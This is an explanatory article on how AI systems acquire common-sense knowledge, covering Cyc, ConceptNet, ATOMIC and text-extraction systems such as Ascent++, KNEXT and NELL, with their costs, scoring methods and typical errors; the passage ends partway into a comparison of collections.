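# Acquiring common-sense knowledge for AI systems and the obstacles to using it in reasoning

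## What common-sense knowledge is and the forms it can take in a machine

Common-sense knowledge is general knowledge about objects, events, people and their purposes that most members of a community share and seldom state. For example, milk spoils in the heat, a lemon is sour, a door usually needs its knob turned before it opens, and someone whose birthday you forget may be unhappy with you. Liu and Singh, who built one of the large collections of such knowledge, give the last three examples in *ConceptNet* (2004). They point out that "common sense" ordinarily means good judgement, while AI researchers use it for the millions of basic facts and understandings that most people possess. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, once guessed that the number was 30 or 60 million, so even a collection of one million statements may be small.

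"Most members of a community" is a loose condition, because people disagree even about things that are supposed to be common sense. The machine common sense programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, defined common sense as covering things that people can judge "without need for debate", as quoted in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020). But people do debate them. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), 2,046 people rated 4,407 short statements, with about 23 raters per statement. They answered whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. For "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed and all of them expected others to agree. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", only 12 of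 21 agreed. The second question matters as much as the first, because a speaker can safely leave something out only if she knows that her listener already knows it.

Encyclopedic knowledge consists of facts about particular people, places and things, which somebody has usually written down. Mount Fuji's height of 3,776 metres is encyclopedic knowledge, whereas the fact that mountains are high is common sense. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and describes how three postgraduate researchers sorted 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers used to score and compare systems. The two features that best separated the classes were whether people pick the knowledge up from their own experience and whether it rests on mutual belief rather than proof or convention. By this sorting, about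 27% of the benchmark CommonsenseQA and about 56% of its successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0, did not concern common sense. One question in CommonsenseQA 2.0, for example, is about whether electrons are smaller than mesons.

Researchers disagree about whether it is worth separating common-sense from encyclopedic knowledge. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Do and colleagues quote, calls the boundaries "extremely vague" and the effort to make them precise wasted. He is probably right about single borderline statements, but the distinction is useful for large collections of them because encyclopedic facts appear in print far more reliably than common-sense ones, which is part of what researchers call reporting bias. Models may also handle the two differently. Gemini-Pro answered 75.5% of the common-sense items in CommonsenseQA correctly and 80.6% of the others. This is weak evidence about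 present systems because the sample was 300 items per benchmark, all four models tested date from 2023, and one of them, ChatGPT, did slightly better on the common-sense items of the second benchmark.

### The milk on the counter

Common-sense reasoning means drawing everyday conclusions from this knowledge in a particular situation. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who began this line of work in AI, described common-sense thinking in *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) as combining general knowledge with the facts of a situation to decide what to do. An example:

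*Maria left the milk on the counter over a hot weekend.*

Someone who reads that Maria bought milk and left it in the heat over a weekend will infer that the milk has soured, that she won't drink it, and that she didn't mean to leave it there. The sentence contains none of this, and a writer who spelled it all out would sound odd. The reader infers it from general statements, such as that milk sours quickly in the heat, that a weekend is long enough for this to happen, and that people who buy milk don't usually spoil it on purpose.

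Now suppose the carton was unopened long-life milk. It has not soured, Maria can drink it, and she may well have put it on the counter deliberately, because such milk needs no fridge until someone opens it. All three earlier conclusions fail. Each was a default, a conclusion that holds unless something known about the case overrides it. Much everyday knowledge works this way. Liu and Singh give the example that falling off a bicycle gets you hurt, which is often but not always true. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) lists this kind of plausible but unguaranteed inference among five major obstacles to automating common sense.

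The milk example relies on several kinds of knowledge. Physical knowledge concerns how objects and substances behave. In *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), McCarthy imagines spilling the glass of water on his podium. Everyone in the room would expect the glass to break within a fraction of a second and the water not to splash ten feet, without solving the equations of fluid flow. Temporal knowledge concerns order, duration and change. For example, if Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, then Mozart died first. Davis and Marcus use this inference to show how well researchers already understood reasoning about time.

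Social knowledge covers what other people believe, want and feel. McCarthy's example is a patient who won't take a bad-tasting medicine unless somebody convinces him that he needs it. In Maria's case, the example is the assumption that she forgot. Knowledge of goals and means covers what things are for and what an action requires. A fridge is for keeping milk cold, and if Maria wants milk on Monday she must buy another carton. Researchers divide common-sense knowledge in slightly different ways. *The Open Mind Common Sense Project* adds sensory knowledge of how things look and taste. The exact list matters little, because an ordinary conclusion usually draws on more than one kind of knowledge. For example, inferring that Maria will not drink the milk requires a fact about heat and a fact about people.

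### Telling a machine what it lacks

McCarthy's first approach was to give the machine knowledge as explicit statements. *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) proposes an "advice taker", a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, most likely the predicate calculus, a standard notation of logic. It would draw immediate conclusions from a list of premises. Some conclusions would be statements, and others would be commands that the program would carry out. A user could improve its behaviour by adding statements, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and the knowledge it already has.

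McCarthy preferred to instruct machines with statements rather than commands, and his reasons still hold up. A command does one job, while a statement such as "milk sours in the heat" combines with whatever the program already contains. A statement's meaning also depends less on the order in which things are entered, and it has consequences that the user never had to think of. McCarthy did not start from neural networks, then called "nerve nets", because they could represent any behaviour but had no simple way to represent a small, interesting change in behaviour.

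The proposal left open where all the statements would come from. Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task, made that question pressing. McCarthy's 1984 lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* uses the example of MYCIN, which advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis and scored about as well as specialists on the same task. If a user entered that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, tests and antibiotics, but it could not represent illness or death.

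Cases like this led much of the field to treat the supply of knowledge as the bottleneck, and the Cyc project began in 1984 to enter everyday facts by hand. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) accept that missing "obvious" facts were one reason expert systems broke down and that pursuing them was justified, but they deny that facts alone are enough. They see common sense as an ability, the "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in pursuit of practical goals. In their view, a person told to "use a little common sense here" usually knows the relevant fact already but has failed to apply it. Programs that reason in logic also face the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Supplying knowledge is therefore a necessary part of the problem, but researchers disagree about how large a part it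 is.

### Three forms

The oldest form is the explicit statement, which can be a sentence, a logical formula or a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (milk, kept in, fridge). A knowledge base is a stored collection of statements that a program can search. The 2004 version of ConceptNet had 1.6 million links between more than 300,000 concepts, using twenty relations such as "effect of" and "location of". A program reading about Maria could look up "milk", follow the links to "fridge" and "sour", and so connect the two halves of the sentence.

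Zhang and Li, in a chapter of *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), argue that encyclopedic facts usually fit into triples, while common sense is often too implicit to. One difficulty is that the milk triple has no slot for "unless the carton is long-life and nobody has opened it". According to *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021), researchers agree that common-sense knowledge describes objects, their properties and their relations, but disagree on how to formalise it or reason with it.

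A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and stores what it learns in its numerical weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the network processes an enormous body of raw text. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. To predict well after "the milk had stood in the sun for two days and smelled", the network has to favour "sour" over "fresh". The weights therefore come to encode something about milk and heat, although they contain no explicit statement that "milk sours in the heat". *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) attributes models' common sense and wider knowledge of the world to pretraining.

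The remaining form does not use sentences. A video predictor is a neural network that learns from footage to predict what comes next. Shown a glass starting to tip off a table, it has to predict the fall and the spill, even if no one has ever described them in words. Researchers often call such a network a world model, but they use the label loosely. *World Models* (2026), a survey, also cites work that turns language models into world models by adding knowledge of what actions require and cause. The milk example suggests some limits of video. Few clips last a whole weekend, none records a smell, and Maria's intentions appear only through what she does.

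| | Explicit statements | Weights of a language model | Predictor trained on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the entry | Ask questions and compare the answers | Run it on a scene and look at the result |
| Correction | Edit or delete the entry | Train further, or supply the correction with each question | Train on more footage |
| Breadth | What contributors entered | What text mentions or implies | What a camera records |
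| Cost | Labour for each statement | Heavy computing once, then a little per question | Heavy computing once, then more per prediction than a lookup |

Explicit statements are easier to inspect than knowledge held in a model's weights, because anyone can read a single entry. Reading millions of entries is much harder, and Davis and Marcus complained that outsiders could not tell what fraction of Cyc dealt with common sense at all. With weights, an examiner sees only the model's answers, which depend on how she asks. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that adding a cue to think step by step improved models' recall of world knowledge but did not help with mathematics. Training the models further to reason about what they already knew raised scores on one set of trivia questions by 9.9%. The questions were mostly encyclopedic,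 so the size of the effect for common sense is uncertain, but a wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge is missing.

McCarthy's old objection to neural networks still applies to correcting what they have learned. Developers cannot delete a false belief about milk from a model's weights as they would delete a triple from a knowledge graph. They can train the model further, but this risks disturbing other things it has learned. Yet language models have also fulfilled part of McCarthy's 1959 proposal in a way he did not plan. A user who knows nothing about the program can type "this carton is long-life and unopened", and the model will usually take it into account. The correction lasts only while that text remains in the model's context, and the weights do not change.

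Entering statements by hand gives a machine limited breadth. More than 14,000 volunteers typed in the 700,000 sentences from which Liu and Singh generated ConceptNet, or about 50 sentences each. At that rate, Minsky's lower figure of 30 million would take some 600,000 volunteers, even if no two of them entered the same thing. Of ConceptNet's 1.6 million links, about 1.25 million were generic associations between concepts, which leaves roughly 350,000 more specific ones. Language models cover far more ground. Nguyen and colleagues scored each model on how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted that majority correctly, and a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 8.6 percentage points. Even so, 25 of their 35 models scored below the median person. Newer releases have since replaced the strongest of those models. Scoring against the human majority also favours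 humans somewhat, though the result held when the researchers corrected for this.

The forms require different resources. Experts who write formulas are slow and expensive. Volunteers can supply knowledge for what Liu and Singh call a tiny fraction of the cost, but someone still has to think of every statement. Pretraining needs no such labour but takes a great deal of computing, and the cost of learning a single fact, such as the one about milk, can't be separated out. Builders can also combine forms. By 2021, according to *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, the leading techniques already relied largely on language models and supplemented them with knowledge in textual form.

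### What to measure, and the order of the work

Precision is the share of collected statements that are true. Coverage is the share of the knowledge people rely on that a system holds. Suppose people rely on 20 facts about milk, and a knowledge base has 10 statements about it. If 8 of those statements are true and among the 20 facts, and the other 2 are false, its precision is 80% and its coverage is 40%. Accepting doubtful statements usually raises coverage and lowers precision.

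Reliability is how consistently a system gives and applies the right knowledge when someone repeats a question, rewords it or changes it slightly. It matters most for knowledge stored in a model's weights, because the model may produce a fact under one wording but not another. A model that concludes that milk has soured under seven wordings out of ten holds the fact in some sense, but it is too unreliable to make decisions about food.

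Builders first acquire the knowledge from people, text, footage or an existing model, then test how much of it the system has and how reliably the system retrieves it. Next, the system has to apply the knowledge. It must find the few relevant pieces among millions when nobody has mentioned spoilage, and drop the conclusion that the milk will spoil if the carton turns out to be long-life. Finally, the system compares what it expected with what it observes. If a household robot expects sour milk on Monday and finds it fresh, it has made a mistake, and it needs more common-sense knowledge to work out why, for instance by considering whether anyone had opened the carton or whether somebody came home on Saturday and put it in the fridge.

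## Collecting statements from experts and volunteers

The most direct way to give a machine common-sense knowledge is to ask people for it and store what they write. Researchers have asked trained logicians, volunteers on the web and paid crowd workers. These groups produced very different collections, and a statement cost anywhere from nothing to about ten dollars.

### Cyc and the case for writing rules by hand

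Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium of US companies and continued it at his own company, Cycorp, from 1995. The name comes from "encyclopedia", although Lenat mainly wanted to collect the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out.

Lenat (1995) argues in *CYC* for entering common sense by hand. A program could in principle collect it by reading, but would need common sense to understand the text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so the reader has to know something about police and demonstrators. Lenat thought machine learning had the same difficulty, because learners mostly extend what they already know. He therefore planned for staff to write about a million axioms by hand, which the program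 would use from the mid-1990s to learn the rest through reading. He says he began with little hope of success but saw no alternative.

According to Davis and Marcus, the first plan was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles and everything a reader must already know to follow them. Cycorp seems to have dropped this plan early. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes a different method, in which staff examined random pieces of text for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In one sentence, somebody led a horse into a barn while "its head" was still wet. Here "its" must refer to the horse, whereas in "its roof" it would refer to the barn. From this the staff member extracted "horses have heads" and "barns have roofs", then generalised each statement as far as it stayed true by default, for example to "animals have heads".

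General rules kept the work feasible. Recording separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million statements. Cyc's staff instead gave the program the Linnaean classification of species and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

Cyc's language, CycL, is a form of predicate calculus with extensions. The rule about milk would look roughly like this:

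```
(forAll ?MILK (forAll ?PERIOD
  (implies
    (and (isa ?MILK Milk)
         (storedAt ?MILK RoomTemperature ?PERIOD)
         (longerThan ?PERIOD (DaysFn 1)))
    (stateAfter ?MILK ?PERIOD Sour))))
```

In English, the rule is that any milk kept at room temperature for more than a day is sour at the end of that period. The names are illustrative, but the form follows a rule about parents loving their children in Lenat's slides *The Promise and Limitations of AI* (2019). The variables ?MILK and ?PERIOD let one rule cover any milk and any period. Unlike a triple, the rule also has separate places for its conditions. Nearly every rule in Cyc is a default, and staff can attach exceptions to it, in this case for unopened long-life cartons. Cyc's inference engine, the software that derives conclusions from the rules, could combine this rule with another about people avoiding sour milk and conclude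 that Maria won't drink hers. It can also print each step and the source of each rule.

### Keeping conflicting assumptions apart

Many everyday statements contradict each other if a program stores them all in one place. For example, you can usually see people's noses, but in total darkness you can't see anything. Cyc handles this by placing every assertion in one or more contexts, called microtheories. A context states its background assumptions once, so individual rules needn't repeat them. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) describes a context that assumes ordinary temperatures and pressures and contains statements such as "Fluorine is a gas."

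Assertions must be consistent within a context but not across contexts. A household context could contain "sour milk is waste" and a cheese-making context "sour milk is ready for the next step". When the program carries an assertion from one context into another, it must attach any assumptions that the two don't share. The statement about noses therefore enters the darkness context with the condition "if there is enough light", which is false there. Contexts also separate fiction from fact. In the Star Wars context Cyc can list several Jedi, but in the real-world context it reports that there are none. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

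### What a rule in Cyc costs

Lenat and Cycorp published totals for person-years of work and for assertions at several dates, and dividing the first by the second gives the average labor per assertion. The calculation below assumes 2,000 working hours a year. For 2019, for example, 2,000 person-years is 240 million minutes, which for 24.5 million rules comes to about 10 minutes per rule.

| Date of figures | Effort | Assertions | Time for each | Money for each |
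|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100 person-years | 1 million | 12 minutes | not stated |
| 2019 | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | 24.5 million | 10 minutes | $8 |
| 2021 | over 2,000 person-years, about $250 million | over 25 million | 10 minutes | $10 |

These are rough averages that include the effort of building the inference engine and, presumably, work for clients, so writing a rule took less. Lenat also calls the number of assertions a red herring, since one good general rule can replace a million narrow ones.

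Still, if the first million axioms had made later ones much easier to add, as he originally argued they would, the labour per assertion should have fallen sharply after 1995. Instead, the 23.5 million assertions that Cyc gained between 1995 and 2019 took almost ten minutes each. Software helped the staff to generalise rules and find contradictions, but a person still checked each axiom before it went in. Hiring more people didn't help much either, because larger teams generally produced less in total, which Lenat and Marcus attribute to a loss of coherence and longer reporting chains.

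Lenat died in 2023. The project continues, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), but its owner restricts access to the full knowledge base. Cycorp released a free portion, OpenCyc, whose last version, from 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of them classifications such as "a dog is a mammal". Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017.

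### Volunteers: Open Mind Common Sense and ConceptNet

Open Mind Common Sense collected statements from volunteers instead of experts. Marvin Minsky, Push Singh, Catherine Havasi and others at the MIT Media Lab started it in 1999 and opened it to the public a year later. Anyone could visit the website and enter what they knew in plain English, such as "A coat is used for keeping warm" or "People want good coffee". By the time the project ended in 2016, it had collected more than a million English statements from more than 15,000 people, as well as statements in other languages.

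At first the site accepted any sentence, and a program had to work out its structure afterwards. Later it offered templates with blanks to fill in, such as "___ is used for ___". Each template corresponds to one relation, so a completed template needs little further conversion. For free sentences, a shallow parser, which recognises phrases without analysing the full grammar, looks for the same patterns. "A coat is used for keeping warm" becomes the triple (coat, used for, keep warm). A program builds the ConceptNet graph by converting the whole collection in this way and joining triples that share a concept.

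At half a minute per sentence, unpaid volunteers could type a million sentences in about 8,300 hours, or roughly four person-years. Cyc's staff took a hundred person-years to write their first million assertions. This comparison overstates the volunteers' efficiency, because nobody checked their sentences as carefully and a sentence about coats contains less information than a rule with variables and conditions.

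Havasi and her colleagues also tried to fill gaps in the graph with a method called AnalogySpace. It uses a table A with a row for each concept and a column for each feature, such as "people drink it" or "found in a fridge". Most cells are empty. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, approximates the table as a product of three smaller ones, A ≈ UΣVᵀ, keeping only the strongest patterns. Multiplying the smaller tables back together puts scores into cells that were empty. If yoghurt shares most of milk's features, "found in a fridge" gets a high score for yoghurt even if no volunteer entered it. Powdered milk could get a high score for the same reason, even though it doesn't need a fridge.

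ConceptNet remains useful as free data, although the volunteer website that first supplied its contents has closed. In 2010 Havasi and others founded Luminoso, a company that uses the graph to analyse surveys and product reviews, and Chaudhri and colleagues still list ConceptNet among the successful knowledge resources.

### Paid workers: ATOMIC

ConceptNet contains much more about objects than about what people do and why. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published *ATOMIC*, a collection of if-then statements that paid crowd workers wrote. Each starts from a short event with placeholders for the people, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". Workers answered questions about the event that covered nine relations. Six are PersonX's intention, what PersonX had to do beforehand, what the event suggests about PersonX's character,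 its effects on PersonX, how PersonX then feels, and what PersonX wants next. The other three are the effects on anyone else involved, how they feel, and what they want.

For "PersonX leaves the milk out all weekend", workers might write that PersonX first took the milk from the fridge, is forgetful, feels annoyed and wants to buy more. Much of what a reader infers about Maria is of this kind, and a list of facts about objects would not include it under "milk".

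ATOMIC has about 877,000 statements on some 24,000 events, or about 36 per event and four for each relation an event has. Workers had to pass a qualifying test before contributing, and other workers later judged a sample of the statements, accepting about 86%. At that rate, about 120,000 of the statements would be wrong or doubtful. If a worker earns $12 an hour and writes a short phrase in half a minute, a statement costs ten cents before checking, which is much closer to the cost of a volunteer's statement than to the cost of one in Cyc. In 2020 its developers merged ATOMIC with part of ConceptNet and new material into a graph of 1.33 million statements. The collection has since served mainly as training data for language models.

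### Logic or loose wording

The main choice in all these projects is between logic, which is slow to write but supports exact inference, and loose sentences or triples, which anyone can supply but whose meaning is vague. Davis and Marcus show this vagueness in a small fragment of ConceptNet. The node "cook" stands for a profession in the link "cook is a person" and for an activity in "oven used for cook". Cooks and cakes both have the link "used for satisfy hunger", so a robot that took the links literally might cook a person to feed its owner. Triples also have no place for a third party. They can record that a restaurant is used for satisfying hunger and for making money, but not that the customers get the first benefit and the owner the second.

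Cyc's logic avoids these confusions because a rule has to specify who does what and when. But its inferences are inexact because almost all of its premises are defaults, which can have exceptions. Lenat claims in his slides that proofs 10,000 steps long are still valid, but that holds only if every premise is true without exception. To conclude that a man watching his daughter take her first step is smiling, Cyc uses six premises, including "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". If each held independently in 95% of cases, all six would hold together in only about 74%. Lenat and Marcus accept this and call the result a strong argument rather than a proof.

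A language that can express almost anything people say is also too expressive for a general reasoning program to handle quickly. Cycorp addressed this with more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem, such as following chains of "located in" links. A general theorem prover was supposed to handle the rest, but Lenat admits in a footnote that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row and that the team switched it off around 2013. Cyc may therefore fail to answer a question even when its rules imply the answer.

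Logic is worth the effort where a wrong step has serious consequences and the rules are stable, as in tax calculations, one of the cases in which Chaudhri and colleagues prefer curated knowledge. For broad everyday knowledge, loose statements seem more worthwhile, particularly now that language models can read them as ordinary English. A model that reads "cooks and cakes both help with hunger" is unlikely to confuse cooks with cakes, because it can interpret the sentence using other knowledge, which a program that only follows links lacks.

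### How the collections go wrong

Missing obvious facts are the most common fault and the hardest to notice. When one is missing, the program doesn't draw the conclusion and gives no error message. Contributors leave out obvious facts for the same reason people leave them out in conversation. Cyc's method is a good way to find these gaps. It involves taking a sentence from a random text, listing what a reader must know to understand it, and looking up each item.

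Applications give another check on how much Cyc covers. Lenat reports that Cyc already had 99.5% of the knowledge needed for a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic select patients for clinical research, because staff had to add only 120,000 rules. But 120,000 is about 0.5% of the 24.5 million rules in the whole knowledge base, most of which have nothing to do with patients, so the percentage appears to reflect Cyc's size rather than how well it covered the task. A more informative figure is that 1,790 of the 1,879 assertions used in a typical query (95%) were already in Cyc before 2007. That is good evidence that general rules get reused, but it leaves out questions that Cyc couldn't answer.

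Duplicates are easier to find. Volunteers can't see everything others have entered, so they enter the same fact in different wordings. This wastes effort, although repeated entries can also serve as votes that a statement is true. Using trained staff doesn't prevent redundancy. Davis and Marcus quote a 2010 study of ResearchCyc, the version of Cyc for academic users. The study found over 20,000 contexts in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep, with many redundant links and some contexts that were almost empty.

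Statements can contradict each other when they leave out the conditions under which they hold. ConceptNet records both that a cake is in an oven and that people eat cake, which can't be true of the same cake at the same time. Some of its links always hold, such as "eating involves swallowing", while others hold only sometimes, such as "a person is at a restaurant". The graph fragment that Davis and Marcus examined doesn't distinguish between them. A knowledge engineer could fix each case, but Davis and Marcus expect the cost to be enormous and doubt that crowds could learn to do it.

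Coverage is uneven because it depends on the contributors. Volunteers enter what comes to mind first, ATOMIC's workers wrote only about the events they received, and Cyc grew faster in areas where it had clients, such as medicine and intelligence analysis. Testing only popular topics will overestimate the coverage of any of these collections. It is better to sample topics first, including dull ones, and then count the relevant statements on each.

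### Cyc's record and the proposal to join it to language models

In 1995 Lenat asked how far users would get with a simpler system than Cyc, without common-sense knowledge, and wrote that experience would settle the question. He expected Cyc to help with search, spelling correction, translation and speech recognition. One example was the typing error "sock" for "dock", which only a reader who knew about docks would catch. Thirty years later, Chaudhri and colleagues report great progress on these tasks, much of it through neural networks and knowledge graphs. They still consider the question open because robot builders, for example, have to assemble common-sense knowledge again for each project.

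By 2023 Lenat, too, wanted to combine approaches. His co-author Gary Marcus had complained eight years earlier that Cycorp had published no systematic evaluation of Cyc. Their joint paper proposes that Cyc check language models' output, explain the models' conclusions step by step, and derive millions or billions of obvious statements to train them on. For example, people believe that cats can breathe, but hardly anyone writes it down. In return, a language model would translate English into CycL, taking over much of the slow work of entering knowledge. When Cycorp's staff asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris, the output looked impressive at first, but it represented the date as touching the object, and several of the names were wrong. Language models have since become much better at writing formal languages, so this half of the proposal is now more practical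 than when the paper was written.

The case for training on Cyc's conclusions is less convincing. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc could derive trillions of trillions of statements, but many would resemble their example, the number of thumbs Lincoln's great-grandmother had. A billion conclusions from the same rules add little about subjects the rules don't cover. Cyc has nearly reached Minsky's lower guess of 30 million pieces of common sense, but its founder concedes that it is often not broad or deep enough. Either the guess was too low or many of Cyc's assertions are not the ones people rely on.

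Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), concludes that Cyc failed, because the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Stephen Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" but thinks it showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone. Cyc did find paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the system spotted possible insider dealing from an organisational chart. Two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit together know each other. Lenat wanted this sort of inference, but one example is little evidence of how often the system succeeds.

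Cyc is harder to judge because it is closed. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this is partly why Cyc had a lukewarm reception elsewhere, and raises the same objection to pairing it with language models. Liu is probably right about the original plan, since Cyc never became able to learn mostly by itself. Unless Cycorp opens the knowledge base, outsiders can't test whether its rules would improve a present-day model. Chaudhri and colleagues propose starting again in the open, with small knowledge modules that many groups maintain and that an engineer could install as easily as a Python library.

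## Extracting statements from text

Extraction programs collect common-sense statements from text that people wrote for other reasons, so nobody has to enter them by hand. Lenat doubted that this could work, because a program would need common sense to understand what it read. The builders of extraction programs assume that partial understanding is enough if the program analyzes the grammar of each sentence and compares many sentences. Some sentences state the knowledge directly. Zang, Cao and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition*, report that a Google search for "houses have doors" returned 26,500 results. The same fact can also be inferred from "he entered the house through its open door".

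### One sentence through the procedure

A typical system chooses its sources, finds candidate statements, merges rewordings of the same statement, scores the results and filters out the bad ones. The order of the later steps varies, and most systems filter more than once. Ascent++ is a convenient example because Tuan-Phong Nguyen's Saarland University dissertation, *Large-Scale Acquisition of Refined Commonsense Knowledge* (2024), gives counts for each step. The example below follows the sentence "Elephants use their trunks to pick up objects and drink water" through these steps.

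The source is C4, a cleaned collection of 365 million English web pages. An earlier version of the system, Ascent, used only a search engine's top results, which limited how much it could find.

A parser, a program that analyses grammar, first marks how the words in the sentence depend on each other. The extractor then treats each verb as a possible relation and looks for its subject and object. Here it produces (elephants, use, their trunks) twice, once with the purpose "pick up objects" and once with the purpose "drink water". Purpose is one of eight kinds of facet, a label for the circumstances in which a statement holds. Other kinds include location, time and degree. Ascent++ also accepts narrower subjects, such as "newborn elephant". Facets and narrower subjects can express conditions that a bare triple leaves out. For instance, "long-life milk" could be its own subject, without a statement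 that it needs a fridge.

The whole crawl yields eight billion candidates. To be kept, a statement about elephants must come from a page with between 3 and 40 such statements. A page with fewer is probably about something else, and one with more may be a machine-generated shopping catalogue. The page must also resemble Wikipedia's article on elephants. For the subject "bus", this check separates pages about vehicles from pages about computer networks. Finally, the same triple must occur at least three times. These rules leave 165 million candidates, 15 million of them distinct, for the 10,000 everyday concepts that Nguyen chose.

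The program merges rewordings by converting each triple into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar meanings, and grouping triples whose embeddings nearly coincide. "Elephant eats plants", "elephant feeds on plants" and "elephant consumes plants" become one group with a single count, which is more informative than three separate counts. This reduces 15 million triples to 7.5 million groups. A cleaning step then drops triples to which GPT-2, a small language model, assigns very low probability, and removes unwanted phrases on a hand-made list of about 200. It keeps at most 1,000 statements per subject, which leaves two million.

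Each surviving statement gets two scores. Salience is how readily people think of the property when they think of the subject, and typicality is how far the property holds for individual members of the class. Ascent++ estimates salience from the number of mentions *n*, relative to the rarest and most frequent statements about the same subject:

```
salience   = (log n − log n_min) / (log n_max − log n_min)
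typicality = 0.324 × modifier + 0.428 × salience + 0.088 × neutrality
```

The modifier is 1.0 for words like "all" and "always", 0.9 for "most", 0.1 for "rarely", and 0.5 if there is no such word. Neutrality is 1 if the source sentences are emotionally neutral and 0 otherwise. The weights come from a regression on 500 human-labelled examples. In an invented example, the statement about trunks occurs 96 times, the least frequent elephant statement 3 times and the most frequent 3,072 times. The salience of the trunk statement is then log 32 / log 1,024 = 0.5. With no modifier and neutral sources, its typicality is 0.162 + 0.214 + 0.088, or about 0.46 out of a possible 0.84.

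The run took about three days on a large computing cluster, compared with about 2,000 person-years of work on Cyc. One weakness of the typicality formula is that it gives the most weight to the number of mentions. A neutral statement about "all elephants" with the minimum number of mentions scores 0.41, while the most frequently mentioned statement scores 0.68 even if no source specifies how many elephants it applies to.

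### KNEXT and NELL

Lenhart Schubert and his colleagues at the University of Rochester began developing KNEXT before 2002. It extracts what sentences imply in passing. Schubert and Tong's *Extracting and Evaluating General World Knowledge from the Brown Corpus* illustrates this with a line of fiction in which Rilly or Glendora "had entered her room while she slept" and brought back her washed clothes. KNEXT used a version of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, with the grammar of each sentence already marked.

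The program matches the phrases of a sentence against about 80 patterns and builds rough logical formulas from the smallest phrases upwards. At each level it removes details that the next level doesn't need. For example, "her washed clothes" produces the proposition that clothes can be washed and is then shortened to "clothes". The program also replaces names with types, so Rilly becomes "a named entity". The output for this sentence is that a named entity may enter a room, that a female individual may sleep, have a room and have clothes, and that clothes can be washed.

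KNEXT produced 117,326 distinct propositions from the corpus, more than two per sentence. Five judges rated a sample of 250. Each judge accepted between 49% and 64% as reasonable general claims, but only 28% satisfied all five, partly because the judges often disagreed about which statements were too obscure or too hard to understand. About 73% of the propositions from two plainly written stories were acceptable, compared with 41% to 55% from two philosophical and theological essays.

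Nearly all these propositions contain "may" or "can", which makes them easy to get right but limits their usefulness. A house may have a slate roof, for example, but knowing this doesn't help a program guess what a particular roof looks like.

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, in 2010 with a fixed list of categories and relations to look for and a few examples of each. The program found the wording that appeared around these examples on web pages, used that wording to find more examples, and repeated the process continuously. The group reported that NELL had collected about 242,000 statements after 67 days and estimated that 74% were correct.

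Because each round of NELL's learning built on the last, errors spread. Once NELL had classed "Internet cookies" as baked goods, sentences about deleting cookies led it to class computer files as baked goods too. Many of its categories covered named things such as cities and companies, so much of what it learned was encyclopedic. Schubert's project page, *Deriving General World Knowledge from Texts and Taxonomies*, describes KNEXT, which takes the opposite approach, using general rules of grammar to pick up whatever relationships a text contains.

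### Size against quality

*Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums* (Romero, Razniewski and colleagues, 2019) describes Quasimodo, a system that extracts knowledge from questions. Someone who types "why do cats purr" into a search engine takes it for granted that cats purr. Search companies don't publish their query logs, so Quasimodo samples them through auto-completion. It enters "why do cats", records the suggestions, then tries "why do cats a", "why do cats b" and so on. It also collects questions from forums such as Reddit. Simple rules turn "why are chimpanzees endangered" into "chimpanzees are endangered", and ordinary extraction tools convert the result into triples. The first version contained 2.3 million statements about 80,000 subjects.

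Nguyen compared the main collections by showing samples to paid raters. He estimated coverage by counting how many of 22,600 human-written sentences about everyday things appeared in each collection in the same or nearly the same words.

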